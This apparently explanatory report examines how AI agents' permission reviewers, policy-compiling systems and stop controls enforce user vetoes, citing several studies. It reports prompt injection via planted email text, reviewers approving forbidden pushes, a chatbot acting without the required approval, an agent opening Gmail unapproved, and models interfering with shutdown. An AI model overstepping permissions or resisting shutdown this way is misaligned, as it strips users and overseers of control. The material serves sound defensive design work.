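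Yang and colleagues found a weakness in how the reviewer combines its ratings of user authorisation and risk. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always mentioning that the action was small or reversible. A user who forbids a push has already decided that it matters, so a reviewer that finds permission missing shouldn't approve the push just because the damage would be limited.

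When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex instructs the agent not to try to get the same result indirectly. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again. This is a good way to record consent because approval of one command can't become a general permission.

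If a programmer writes "leave the tests folder alone" and the agent edits a test anyway, neither Claude Code's reviewer nor Codex's would normally examine the edit, because it falls within Claude Code's project exemption and Codex's sandbox. To enforce the instruction, the programmer needs a deny rule or a read-only folder.

### Google's checks in Chrome

A sandbox around the project is less useful for a browser agent, since most of the agent's actions affect outside websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google uses a model to check each action and asks the user about a few sensitive ones.

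The checking model, called the User Alignment Critic, runs after the agent has planned an action. It receives a description of the action but no web content, so a malicious page can't feed it instructions directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's stated goal, the critic rejects it and sends the reason to the planning model. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

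Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The list of sensitive sites is fixed, so this check doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases, payments and messages, saying the agent "will try to pause" first. Google's *The new era of browsing* likewise says the agent is designed to ask before it makes a purchase or posts on social media.

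| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most, except reading and edits within the project | Requests to leave the sandbox and some tool calls | Each action the agent plans |
| What it reads | User messages, project instructions, tool calls | User messages, visible updates, tool calls and results | A description of the action |
| Published miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | None |

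The two miss rates come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that Codex's reviewer is better.

Google's critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal, so it can miss an action the user forbade. If someone writes "find me a cheap flight to Lisbon, but don't book anything", booking the flight would serve the goal, and the critic can catch it only if it treats the ban as part of that goal. Chrome's separate confirmation before payment is probably the better protection, and because it appears rarely, the user is more likely to read it.

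### When a model approves without telling the user

The companies argue that an automatic reviewer that catches most dangerous actions is an improvement on what people do without one. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated users who switch to Full Access, where Codex enforces no limits, or approve commands they don't understand. Others write very broad rules. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", and one had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

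Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, focus more on whether users know that a model is deciding for them and can stop it. They examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most let users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little control over.

Their clearest example is the Claude chatbot, which had three settings for each connected tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the tool for doing so was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request was labeled as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Users could prevent it only by blocking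 the tool.

"Ask me first" is itself a veto, and the chatbot broke it even if it guessed correctly that the user wanted a draft, as it may well have. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the setting also gave users a false idea of how much they controlled, so someone who relied on it would have had no reason to add another safeguard.

Michael and Roesner distinguish this hidden review from Claude Code's auto mode, which users can turn off. Codex's reviewer was also optional and off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have it approve web requests while leaving email approvals to a person.

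Claude Code users can still use an ask rule to keep part of the decision for themselves, but many will not have chosen auto mode. It became the default on several plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, version 2.1.283 made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default. Anthropic says auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt clearly depends on them.

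The products also differ in how well a user can understand a decision. Claude Code can print all its built-in rules, but in most sessions the only reason it gives for a refusal is "Blocked by classifier". Codex's reviewer returns a written rationale, and OpenAI publishes its default policy.

### Keeping a reviewer up to date

A classifier can block outside destinations only if it has a definition of "outside". By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts the working folder and the repository's own servers. Anthropic advises users to describe everything else in prose, as they would to a new engineer: the company's code hosts, storage, internal websites, and systems that hold sensitive data. Missing entries lead to mistaken blocks, and the classifier may go on trusting a service the company has abandoned if its entry is outdated.

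Claude Code can draft these descriptions from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. It can also point out ambiguous rules among a user's custom ones. The user still has to check the draft, because it describes what the agent has been using, which may include things the agent shouldn't have used.

In Claude Code, a user who adds a rule has to include the entry `"$defaults"` in the list to keep the built-in rules. Without it, a soft-denial list containing only "never change the production database by hand" removes the built-in protections against force-pushes, production deployments and everything else on the default list. The settings menu adds the entry automatically, but users who edit the file directly have to remember it. Codex has a similar problem, and OpenAI tells users to copy the whole default policy before changing it. After that, they presumably have to merge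 OpenAI's later improvements themselves.

The built-in rules change often. Anthropic lists new categories of blocked actions in Claude Code versions 2.1.195, 2.1.198 and 2.1.200, including disabling a security test and deleting shared temporary files by wildcard. Before version 2.1.200, the classifier trusted any server that the agent added to the repository during a session. Other changes loosened rules, such as the one on pushes to the default branch. A programmer who relies on the classifier to enforce a veto should test it again after an update, or move the veto into an ask or deny rule.

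Each review also takes time and tokens. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the classifier's tokens, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers. Narrow allow rules still let some shell commands run without review. Users can close this gap by sending every shell command to the classifier, but those commands then have to wait for its decision.

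## Turning a spoken "no" into an enforceable rule

A classifier can apply a veto in the user's own words, but it may judge the same action differently at different times. Ordinary code is consistent, but it can only check exact conditions, such as whether an address ends in "@acme.com". A person or program has to translate the user's sentence into such a condition, and any mistake in the translation becomes part of the rule.

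### Five steps from a sentence to a rule

Suppose a manager at Acme asks an agent to help plan closing an office and adds, "Don't email anyone outside the company about this."

1. The software has to notice the veto. This one is plain, but "I'd rather the staff didn't hear yet" is a veto too. The small model that Wang and colleagues used to extract users' rules missed some of them.
2. It has to settle what the sentence leaves open. "This" could mean the closure or everything in the conversation. "Email" may or may not include calendar invitations and shared documents. The manager hasn't mentioned when the ban ends or whether Acme's outside lawyers are an exception.
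3. It writes a rule using facts the harness can check, such as the tool's name, the recipients and the date.
4. It shows the rule to the manager, who can correct it.
5. It stores the rule where the agent can't change it, unlike the settings that the Dispach agent edited.

### Rules for the company email

The table applies three possible rules to four emails.

| Email | Should the agent send it? | "Never email Dana" | "Never email outside Acme" | "No outside email containing 'closure'" |
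|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closure plan, to Dana, an outside consultant | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The closure plan, to another consultant | No | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| An invoice, to a customer | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| A request to the cleaning firm to stop work in June | Probably not | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

The rule about Dana is too narrow, but a harness could easily produce it if the manager had objected when the agent was about to write to Dana. The *Permission system* documentation for AgentScope, a framework for building agents, describes rules that the software drafts from the current tool call. Once the user accepts a rule, the software applies it to identical calls in future, so a rule drafted from an email to Dana wouldn't cover an email to another consultant.

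The ban on all outside email is too broad because it stops the agent from sending invoices. It also has gaps, since an address ending in "@acme.com" may belong to a contractor or to a mailing list with outside members.

The cleaning firm's email never mentions the closure, but a reader could guess it. Deciding whether that counts as emailing "about this" requires judgement and can't be done by matching words or addresses. The manager might even want the email sent.

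### A survey of 21 permission systems

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They classified each system by how the user specifies a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. A system can belong to more than one group.

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Specifying | Ordinary language (6), a fixed menu (5), no way to state a policy (5), security labels on data (3), structured rules (2), any code the user writes (1) |
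| Deriving | Uses the user's policy exactly as given (9), a model predicts the policy from the request or context (7), a model translates what the user wrote (4), ordinary code translates it (2), no translation (1) |
| Enforcing | Ordinary software (12), a model judges each action (3), a model writes checking code for each request (3), the user decides each time (3), other methods or none (3) |

Twelve systems keep the user's effort low, eleven have a formally defined policy language, and twelve enforce policies deterministically, meaning that the same action in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully combines all three. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because they list one system, FORGE, under all three headings. FORGE keeps effort low by having a model translate the user's policy, and the translation has no formal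 guarantee.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a rule later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two adjust their policies based on the user's answers but provide no way to undo the adjustment. The manager's ban should end when Acme announces the closure, but a system that can't drop a rule would keep enforcing it after the announcement.

The five commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions but gave them less choice of what to forbid. Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode had fixed menus of permission settings. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. Claude Code's auto mode accepts a sentence like the manager's, but none of the five had a setting that did.

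### A model that drafts the rules

*Progent* checks tool calls against a policy. In the current version, a model drafts this policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. It later limits the posts to the user's own account. One of the emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger, which could lead the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

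An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks each proposed update. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

An update that narrows the policy takes effect automatically. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval from the user or from settings the user has chosen. This largely addresses the warning about planted text that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* gave for an earlier version. The model can still propose a looser policy, but the solver prevents it from taking effect unnoticed.

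On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.9 percent of runs without a defence, 2.5 percent with only the initial policy and 1.0 percent when the policy was also updated. Every expansion in the updated runs was approved automatically, so the 1.0 percent reflects how well the model drafted rules without human review. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so this review needn't take much time.

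The solver compares one policy with another, not with what the user wrote. If the model's first draft left out the manager's ban on outside email, the solver could not detect the omission. The ban would be safer in what the paper calls a generic policy, which a person writes by hand and which stays the same across tasks. The software checks this policy first, so no rule drafted for a task can allow what the generic policy forbids.

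### Choosing from a menu

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which each application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, might branch into years, months and days. On a dashboard, the user picks a branch and an action, such as reading events in July 2026, and the agent gets no other access to the calendar. The user can also describe a permission in a sentence, which a model turns into a draft for the user to review. The dashboard can show active permissions as plain sentences. When the system refuses access, it shows which part of the request no permission covers.

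With a menu, the user chooses the rule directly, so there is no sentence for a model to misread. But the user can choose only from the distinctions the developer built in. In the calendar example, "write" covers both changing and deleting events, so a user can't allow one and forbid the other unless the developer separates them. An email application could plausibly offer a branch for each recipient's domain, but not one for emails "about the closure".

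AC4A has four modes for handling a refusal. The agent can ask the user for permission, look for a way around the restricted data, or have a model draft the missing permission for the user to confirm. The fourth mode, YOLO, grants whatever permission the model drafts, which would defeat any veto. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simpler menu on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading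 private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed every action individually. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, so the weakness was in how people responded when asked.

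The broad categories may have encouraged that choice. Someone who wants the assistant to book an airport ride can't choose "never" for spending money, and the manager at Acme can't choose it for sending without also blocking internal email.

The study was small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately instead of assigning them at random. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group's result differed reliably only from that of the group that approved every action. The differences in time could be due to chance.

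*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, but no design was best in every case. One assistant in the study turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that such a rule may not fit a later case. If the manager refuses one email to Dana, for example, the software has to guess whether the objection was to Dana, to outsiders or to the topic.

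### Compiling a written policy

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, the successor to PCAS. A model can translate a written policy into rules in Datalog, a logic language originally made for querying databases. A monitor outside the agent records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, the monitor checks it against the rules.

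The paper's main example blocks an outside email if untrusted text influenced it and it carries sensitive data. The manager's ban could take a similar form:

```
AboutPlan(e) :- PlanFile(e).
AboutPlan(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), AboutPlan(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), AboutPlan(a).
```

The first line marks the contents of the plan's files as being about the plan. The second marks everything that depends on them, and the third blocks any outside email with that mark. If the agent had read the plan, this would stop the email to the cleaning firm, whatever its wording. But FORGE treats a model's reply as depending on everything the model has read in the conversation, so after opening the plan, the agent also couldn't send a customer an invoice in that conversation. The rule checks what the agent has read, which software can determine, rather than what the email is about.

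Before a translated policy takes effect, it goes through a coverage check, which confirms that every written requirement has at least one rule, and a faithfulness check, which confirms that every rule has a basis in the text. Other software can look for contradictions and redundant rules. If a check fails, the model may have mistranslated the policy, or the policy may be ambiguous. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee and that the monitor can't add a condition that the rules omit.

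In tests of translated policies on simulated customer service, where the written rules run to hundreds of lines, agents with FORGE completed 81.5 percent of airline tasks, up from 74.7 percent, and 87.4 percent of retail tasks, up from 86.3 percent. FORGE also stopped a coding agent from pushing until security scans had covered all its recent edits, a rule close to "don't push until I review". Strict rules can also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, a FORGE policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but when there was no attack, agents completed only 62.5 percent of tasks, down from 83.7 percent.

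IronCurtain, an open-source assistant by Niels Provos, is meant for people who wouldn't write rules in code. In one sample policy, the agent may email the user's contacts freely, must ask before emailing anyone else and must never delete anything permanently. According to Provos, quoted in Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), one model compiles the policy text into rules, a generator creates test cases to find gaps and contradictions, a verifier compares the rules with the original intent, and a judge refines them. Provos warns on the project's website that people express their intent imprecisely, so the policy can't rule out unintended actions.

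### How often translations are wrong

A rule can be valid code and still forbid the wrong thing. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces policies through the operating system, reports that agents translated 607 written policies in 34 minutes. All the rules compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. This shows that models can write the rule language quickly, but it doesn't measure whether the rules had the right meaning. Many of the policies were easy to get wrong, since 214 contained an exception beginning with "unless" and 28 percent depended on the order of events.

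The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that models usually get the form of a rule right but often get its meaning wrong. No study it covers reports a rate of such errors below 10 percent for open-ended tasks. Asking the user clarifying questions reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Access policies seem to be easier. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports errors on 31 of 714 policy sentences (4.3 percent), compared with 70 for the researchers' earlier system. Their software then wrote each rule back as an English sentence, and a separate model call checked whether the original stated that rule. This and some simpler checks flagged about 75 sentences (10.5 percent) for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. If a reviewer corrected those 26, 5 sentences (0.7 percent) would still be wrong.

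A correct rule can still fail if the software doesn't recognise which tools it covers. Yan had a model sort tools into categories by reading their descriptions. A "never" rule based on its labels missed 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five did not get the same action label every time. At Acme, a tool called "share report" could email outsiders without the software recognising it as an email tool.

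### Does a translating model bring back the problem?

If a model can't be relied on to obey a sentence, it may seem odd to trust a model to translate that sentence into a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems typically leave the translation to a single model call that nobody validates. Ideally, the rule would forbid the same actions as the sentence in every situation the agent could reach, but nobody can check this directly because the sentence is ambiguous.

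The usual reply is that someone can inspect a rule once before it takes effect. *QuadSentinel* (2025), for example, translates policies in advance and lets experts correct the result. The translating model can also work from the user's message alone, before the agent opens any web page or email that might contain planted text. CaMeL protects its plans this way.

An invented example shows why the timing of an error matters. Suppose 100 users each have an agent that attempts a forbidden action 20 times. If a classifier independently misses 5 percent of attempts, about 64 users will suffer at least one breach. If a translator instead gets 5 percent of rules completely wrong, 5 users will suffer 20 breaches each and the other 95 will suffer none. The average number of breaches is the same, but a wrong rule exists before the agent acts, so a review could catch it before it fails on every attempt.

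Inspection works only if the user can understand the rule. The manager probably can't read Datalog, and a model's explanation of the rule may repeat the rule's mistakes. People may also approve drafts out of habit, though one draft per veto is far less to read than dozens of prompts a day. Examples may be easier to judge than the rule. If the software showed the manager that the rule would block an invoice to a customer, the manager would see at once that the ban was too broad. But the examples have to include the difficult cases, and both the manager and the software could miss the one involving the cleaning firm.

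For this veto, it is probably best to turn only part of the sentence into a rule. Until Acme announces the closure, the harness could require the manager's approval for every email with an outside recipient. Software can check the addresses, and the manager can judge whether each email reveals the plan. Keeping the original sentence in the prompt as well should reduce the number of approval requests. But if the agent sends hundreds of outside emails a day, the manager will soon stop reading the requests, and the broader ban or FORGE's rule about what the agent has read would be safer.

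## Stopping a running agent and withdrawing permission

A rule can be set before the agent starts work, but an order to stop usually comes when the agent is already doing something the user dislikes, so the agent has to receive the order quickly as well as obey it.

Suppose an agent runs one command that deletes 600 emails at 10 per second, and the user notices after 10 seconds, when 100 are gone. If the harness kills the command a second later, the user loses 110 emails. If the harness holds the user's message until the command finishes, the user loses all 600, and the model still has to read the message and comply. Some actions finish too quickly for either method, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a stop order is a poor substitute for a ban on irreversible actions.

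### When "stop" is text for the model

By default, OpenClaw passes a new message into the work already under way. It calls this steering. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes what happens to a message such as "Stop, those are the wrong emails".

1. OpenClaw puts the message in a queue. The user can see it in the chat before the model has read it.
2. Any tool call that is already running continues to its end.
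3. If the model has requested several calls to run one after another, OpenClaw skips those that remain once the first has started. If the model has requested them in parallel, OpenClaw launches them all and skips none.
4. OpenClaw adds the message after the tool results, and the model reads it before its next step.
5. The model decides what to do about it.

Even the third step does not stop every request, because OpenClaw still runs the first one if the message arrives while the model is writing them.

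Claude Code similarly passes a typed message to Claude as soon as the current tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. In GitHub's Copilot software kit, a new message waits for the next turn by default, but a developer can have it delivered before the next call to the model.

A request to stop, written in ordinary language, is another instruction in the agent's prompt, sent after the work has begun. OpenClaw warns that such a request doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. Its stop commands use a separate cancellation path and report the outcome.

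### How OpenClaw recognises a stop order

OpenClaw decides in ordinary code, without calling the model, whether a message is a stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the code originally accepted `/stop` and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message.

This probably explains why Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone in February 2026. A plain "stop" should have worked, but her three orders, "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", didn't match the list, so OpenClaw would have treated them as ordinary messages to a busy agent.

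The change expanded the list from 6 entries to 20, including Yue's second and third orders, and made the code ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Version 2026.2.24 added "do not do that" and stop words in other languages, according to release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published at about the time Yue's post was spreading. All three of Yue's orders now cancel the work. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also has "halt" but no longer has "wait".

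The phrase must still be the entire message, so "Stop, those are the wrong emails" goes to the model. Looser matching would catch more real orders to stop, but it could also cancel everything when a user writes "stop the newsletter from going out on Friday". Exact matching is predictable for someone who knows the list of phrases, but a panicking user is unlikely to look it up. A stop button avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on wording.

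### Cancelling from the harness

When the harness cancels the work, the stop doesn't depend on the model's output. In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the current turn and immediately sends any messages the user has queued. That helps if the queued message is a correction, but an earlier "push it when you're done" would go out too. The user can take back a queued message by pressing the up arrow before Esc.

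Another shortcut, Ctrl+Enter, sends queued messages immediately, but it isn't a stop control. Any running shell commands or subagents that can move to the background continue there while Claude reads the message.

Adding a comment to a refusal can also affect whether Claude stops. According to Anthropic, choosing "No" at a permission prompt in the main conversation ends the turn if the user adds no comment. If the user adds one, Claude receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working. Someone who chooses "No" and types "stop everything" is therefore relying on the model to comply, because the harness ends the turn only when the "No" has no comment.

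Cancelling abruptly can leave a job half done, so some frameworks wait for a safe point. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* shows how developers can set a time limit on that wait in the Eino framework. In its example, Eino forcibly cancels the agent and any sub-agents after five seconds. At the rate in the email example, the agent would affect another 50 emails in that time. OpenAI's Agents SDK stops a streaming run immediately by default, but developers can let the current turn finish first.

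A stop button may end less of an agent's work than it appears to. When a user clicks stop on an agent in Slack, Slack halts any messages the agent's app is streaming and notifies the app. The app's developer has to write the code that ends the remaining work and updates the status shown to the user.

### What keeps running

The same command ends different things in different products.

| Product | What `/stop` ends |
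|---|---|
| OpenClaw, in a chat | The current work, queued messages and active sub-agents |
| Claude Code, in a background session | The session |
| Codex | Commands running in background terminals |

None of these can recall an email or a payment request that has already reached another company's server.

Codex used to end background terminals whenever the user interrupted a turn. This surprised people who were running a development server, so a later change, included in *Agent IDE* (a project built on Codex's code), keeps the terminals running after an interruption. The user now has to enter `/stop` to end them.

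Claude Code automatically moves most commands to the background when they reach their time limit, instead of stopping them. In a local interactive session, background commands have no time limit. The user can end one from the `/tasks` menu or by exiting Claude Code.

According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, a stop order ends an ordinary command, even one that has moved to the background because it was slow. It does not end a command that the agent deliberately started as an independent service, which continues until someone stops it separately or resets or deletes the session. On a Mac, OpenClaw can lose track of a process that detaches itself from its original command, and that process can continue even after OpenClaw's server program has shut down.

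When an agent asks OpenClaw to kill an active process, the first reply confirms only that OpenClaw received the request. The reply includes the field `terminationConfirmed: false`, and the agent has to check again to learn whether the process ended. An agent that tells the user "I've stopped it" after the first reply may be wrong.

Sending `/stop` in an OpenClaw chat stops the main agent, its sub-agents and any sub-agents those have started. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* says the reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped and the number that failed to stop. The command also cancels follow-up work. Otherwise, a sub-agent's result might restart the main agent a few minutes after the user stopped it.

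After a server restart, OpenClaw resumes eligible sub-agents that the restart interrupted, but not those the user had stopped. However, if another program sends OpenClaw a basic abort request that doesn't identify a particular run, the sub-agents keep working.

Claude Code can repeat a prompt at set times during a session. Closing the session stops the schedule, but Anthropic notes that resuming the session restores most tasks that haven't expired. A user who closed the terminal to get rid of a task could bring it back by resuming the session the next day. Recurring tasks run one last time after seven days, then expire.

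Tasks scheduled in Anthropic's cloud don't depend on the user's computer, so closing a session on that computer doesn't affect them. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn off these tasks for all members, and Anthropic says this also stops existing ones.

In a Claude Code session running in the background, `/exit` only disconnects the user's terminal, and the agent keeps working. Closing a laptop doesn't end the session either. According to Anthropic, background sessions pause when the computer sleeps and resume when it wakes.

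### Withdrawing permission during a task

A user may want to withdraw one of an agent's permissions without stopping the agent. In Claude Code, the user can add a deny rule while the agent is working, and the harness applies it from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code didn't run the command for changing rules until the turn ended, and the agent might have made many more calls by then.

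A new rule can't affect a call that has already started. If the agent is running a script that ends with a push, a ban on pushing won't stop that push. The programmer has to interrupt the script before adding the rule.

OpenClaw instead reads the configured permissions when it accepts a job and keeps them until the job ends. This makes a long job more predictable, but a user who tightens the settings halfway through has to stop the job and start another for the change to apply. Until then, a message saying "you can't use my card any more" can influence the model but doesn't change what the agent is able to do.

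Some products have offered no way to withdraw a permission. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they couldn't revoke its access to a folder within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened. The only remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. Their finding applies to the version they tested, and they note that commercial agents change quickly. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found that options for revoking permission were sometimes missing or deceptive.

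The user can also withdraw permission by cancelling a login key with the service that issued it. The key then stops working for every agent and script that holds it, including any background job the user has forgotten. Legitimate programs that share the key lose access too, which is another reason to give each agent its own. Cancelling the key doesn't retrieve data the agent has already downloaded or undo an order it has placed.

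### What a trained disposition adds

The harness can end a process at a bad moment. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop while it is paying an invoice. If the harness breaks the connection after the bank has received the request but before it replies, the agent has no confirmation that the payment went through. A careless agent might pay again, whereas a well-trained one would check the account, tell the user what it found and let the user decide what to do next.

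OpenClaw gives the agent a reminder of this kind when a command times out, telling it to check for outside effects before retrying. The reminder helps only if the model follows it.

Sometimes the model has no record of what the harness interrupted. If a user moves a Claude Code session to the background while a shell command is running, Claude Code may stop the command to complete the move. Claude then has no record that the command started, and Anthropic warns that Claude may run it again. An agent that routinely checks the current state before a consequential step would be less likely to repeat it.

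After a stop, the model's disposition matters again when the user next writes. Users often ask "What did you delete?", and the agent should answer without treating the question as permission to resume. It should also mention any background jobs and scheduled tasks that are still running, since the user may not know about them. OpenAI's Model Spec includes some of this guidance.

Training alone does not ensure that an agent stops. In 2025, Palisade Research found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The harness should therefore be able to end the work without relying on the model. Where a short delay is harmless, the harness can first give the model a few seconds to finish a step and report, as Eino's time limit allows.

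### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

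Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. The Act classes systems as high-risk by their use, so most coding and inbox agents will probably fall outside the article. An agent that sorts job applications could be covered, but the article gives control to the person overseeing the system, so an applicant would have no right under it to stop the agent.

A "safe state" requires more than ending the conversation. If an employer stopped a recruitment agent but a background job kept sending rejections, the system would hardly have come to a halt. The provider would need to find and end such jobs, and prevent a restart or scheduled task from starting them again.
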